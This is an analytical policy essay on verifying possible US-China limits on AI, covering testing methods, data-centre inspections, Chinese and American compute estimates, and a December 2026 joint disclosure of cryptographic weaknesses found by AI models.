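National AI institutes have done more of the detailed work on testing. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024 and went on to run joint trials of test methods. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. China was not a founder, so the network has mostly compared methods among governments that had little reason to fear one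 another. China would still have to accept any common test agreed there before it could be useful between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

### Should methods come before limits?

Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China first discuss how to test models for extreme risks, such as misuse that neither government could contain alone. A government cannot sensibly promise to hold back dangerous models if nobody can tell which ones are dangerous. AI tests are new and mostly unstandardised in both countries, and models change after release as developers update them and users discover what they can do.

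Methods for checking a limit also take time to develop. The test-detection conference shows that experts can help prepare for a treaty, even though their first figures were too optimistic. If governments wait for a political agreement before they start, they may urgently want a limit after a disaster and have no way to check it. This is the reasoning behind the July letter, and it is a good reason to begin before Washington and Beijing have agreed on anything larger.

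The argument against this order comes from the other Geneva conference. The right inspection method depends on the limit it has to verify. To confirm that no training run exceeds a certain size, inspectors need records from chips. For a limit on using a new model for research, they need access to computer logs, and for a limit on releasing models that can help make weapons, they need secret test questions. Experts who don't know which of these limits their governments might accept could spend years on a system that nobody wants, as the Western missile specialists came close to doing in 1958.

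Technical talks can also take the place of a decision. The American and Chinese governments can exchange test methods indefinitely and call this progress while the American government rules out any pause.

The two cases are easier to reconcile for some subjects than for others. Both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, so experts can work on tests for that ability now, much as they worked on seismographs when both sides wanted a nuclear test ban. Neither government has said it wants to limit its own AI progress, but officials could at least give the experts two or three possible limits to design for, without promising to adopt any.

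### What declared sites would leave out

If each country declared its large data centres and opened them to inspection, the inspections might still miss the danger, much as the European zone of 1958 left out the missiles. The danger could lie in undeclared chips, in better methods that need fewer chips, or in copies of a model already moved out of the declared sites.

Undeclared chips are the least serious of these problems at present, because very few companies can make advanced ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, will limit chip production at Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, until at least 2028. By then, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory and to get about nine times as much computation from each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce about a hundredth of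 Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's total.

Inspectors could therefore start with a short list of factories and follow the chips from there. In 1958 nobody could count Soviet missiles this way. The method would miss chips already sold, and Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using computing power unless the companies that rent it out must identify their customers. In November the Commerce Department restricted such rentals to Chinese companies, but as an export control, which gives China no matching check on the United States.

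Better training methods are a more serious problem. Suppose a hidden site has one hundredth of the capacity of the largest declared one, and the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. After a little more than four years, the hidden site could train a model as capable as the largest site can train today. To keep the same ability out of reach, a limit on computation would have to fall steadily, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

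Copies of a trained model are even harder to find. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few dozen, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Bessent said in May that he aimed to keep models away from non-state actors, but inspecting data centres would do almost nothing to achieve that. Security against theft and some care over which models companies release for public download would help more.

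Declared sites thus cover the training of the strongest models better than the European zone covered a nuclear attack, but they cover the models' use much worse. Governments could reasonably accept inspections of these sites as a check on a promise to delay a new generation of models, but the inspections would give them little reason to believe that no dangerous model was in use elsewhere.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

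In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* compared one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimates that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which must therefore have the equivalent of well over a million. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts and Colossus 2's about 946, so Horinger uses 18 per cent of the power to do 7 per cent of the computing. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

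A government that far behind has reasons to keep its secrets. Inspectors inside Horinger could see how often Huawei's chips failed, how well they worked together and which foreign parts they still needed. American officials could use these facts to tighten export controls. Bessent's belief that China was weak had evidently not made him more lenient. The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent judged on his return that China was "probably many years behind".

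But secrecy can backfire on the weaker side. In 1958 it made the small Soviet missile force seem large, and American fears of that force encouraged the United States to build more missiles. China could make the same mistake with AI. If American officials refuse to pause AI development because they think China is close behind, evidence that it is far behind would remove one of their reasons for hurrying. That is the best argument for Chinese openness, though Beijing would have to rely on Washington to slow down instead of pressing its advantage.

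Bessent's remarks are mixed evidence. According to Lawder's report for Reuters, he said in May that he did not think the United States would be discussing AI with China if China were ahead. This suggests that Washington is negotiating from strength and would not walk away if it found that its lead was larger than it thought. But he also wanted the talks to spread American practices and values, which gives China no reason to open a data centre to inspection.

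Epoch AI based its estimates on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements, and what is known about chip supply and efficiency. Horinger's size is therefore already largely known, and China would give up little secrecy by formally declaring it. Similarly, Moscow gave up less secrecy by accepting inspectors at Stockholm because satellites had already photographed its bases.

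American companies have more to lose from inspections that reveal how chips are used, because their most valuable secrets are training methods, which a Chinese inspector could copy and use on Chinese chips the next month. Revealing the number of chips would mostly expose China's weakness. A fair bargain might need some of both kinds of inspection, or a device that confirms a fact about a training run without showing the inspector anything else. Shavit's fingerprints were meant to work this way, but the step in which the company proves its training record would still need careful protection.

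The imbalance also revives the 1957 dispute over equal areas and equal percentages, and each government could describe its preferred rule as equal treatment. If each country opened 80,000 H100-equivalents to inspection, China would expose nearly all of Horinger and the United States about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. If each opened its whole site, inspectors would see about 14 times as much capacity at Colossus 2 in Tennessee as at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. A common ceiling of 500,000 per site would cut Colossus 2 by more than half and leave Horinger room to grow for years. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead.

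### The cryptography notice of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

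On 2 December, before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. The Record reported that the American government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So two competing companies, their own government and an ally shared a dangerous finding without a treaty, and people outside the companies could check it.

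Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers and endangered nobody. In December, that level of detail could have helped criminals, so the companies warned of the danger but withheld the method.

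Giving notice was comparatively easy here because everyone involved wanted the same result. The companies use the internet's encryption themselves, and the government could protect its networks by acting early. But reporting that a model is itself dangerous could seriously harm its developer. Earlier in 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar abilities in it. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to look less hard for such abilities, or to describe them cautiously.

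Warning a rival government would be even harder. Chinese banks and ministries also depend on encryption, and a message through the new channel could help them protect it. But if the message named the weak algorithms, Chinese intelligence could look for the flaw and read other people's traffic before those people had changed their systems. If it didn't name them, Chinese officials would learn little that wasn't in the newspapers, and might wonder which of their own messages the Americans were already reading.
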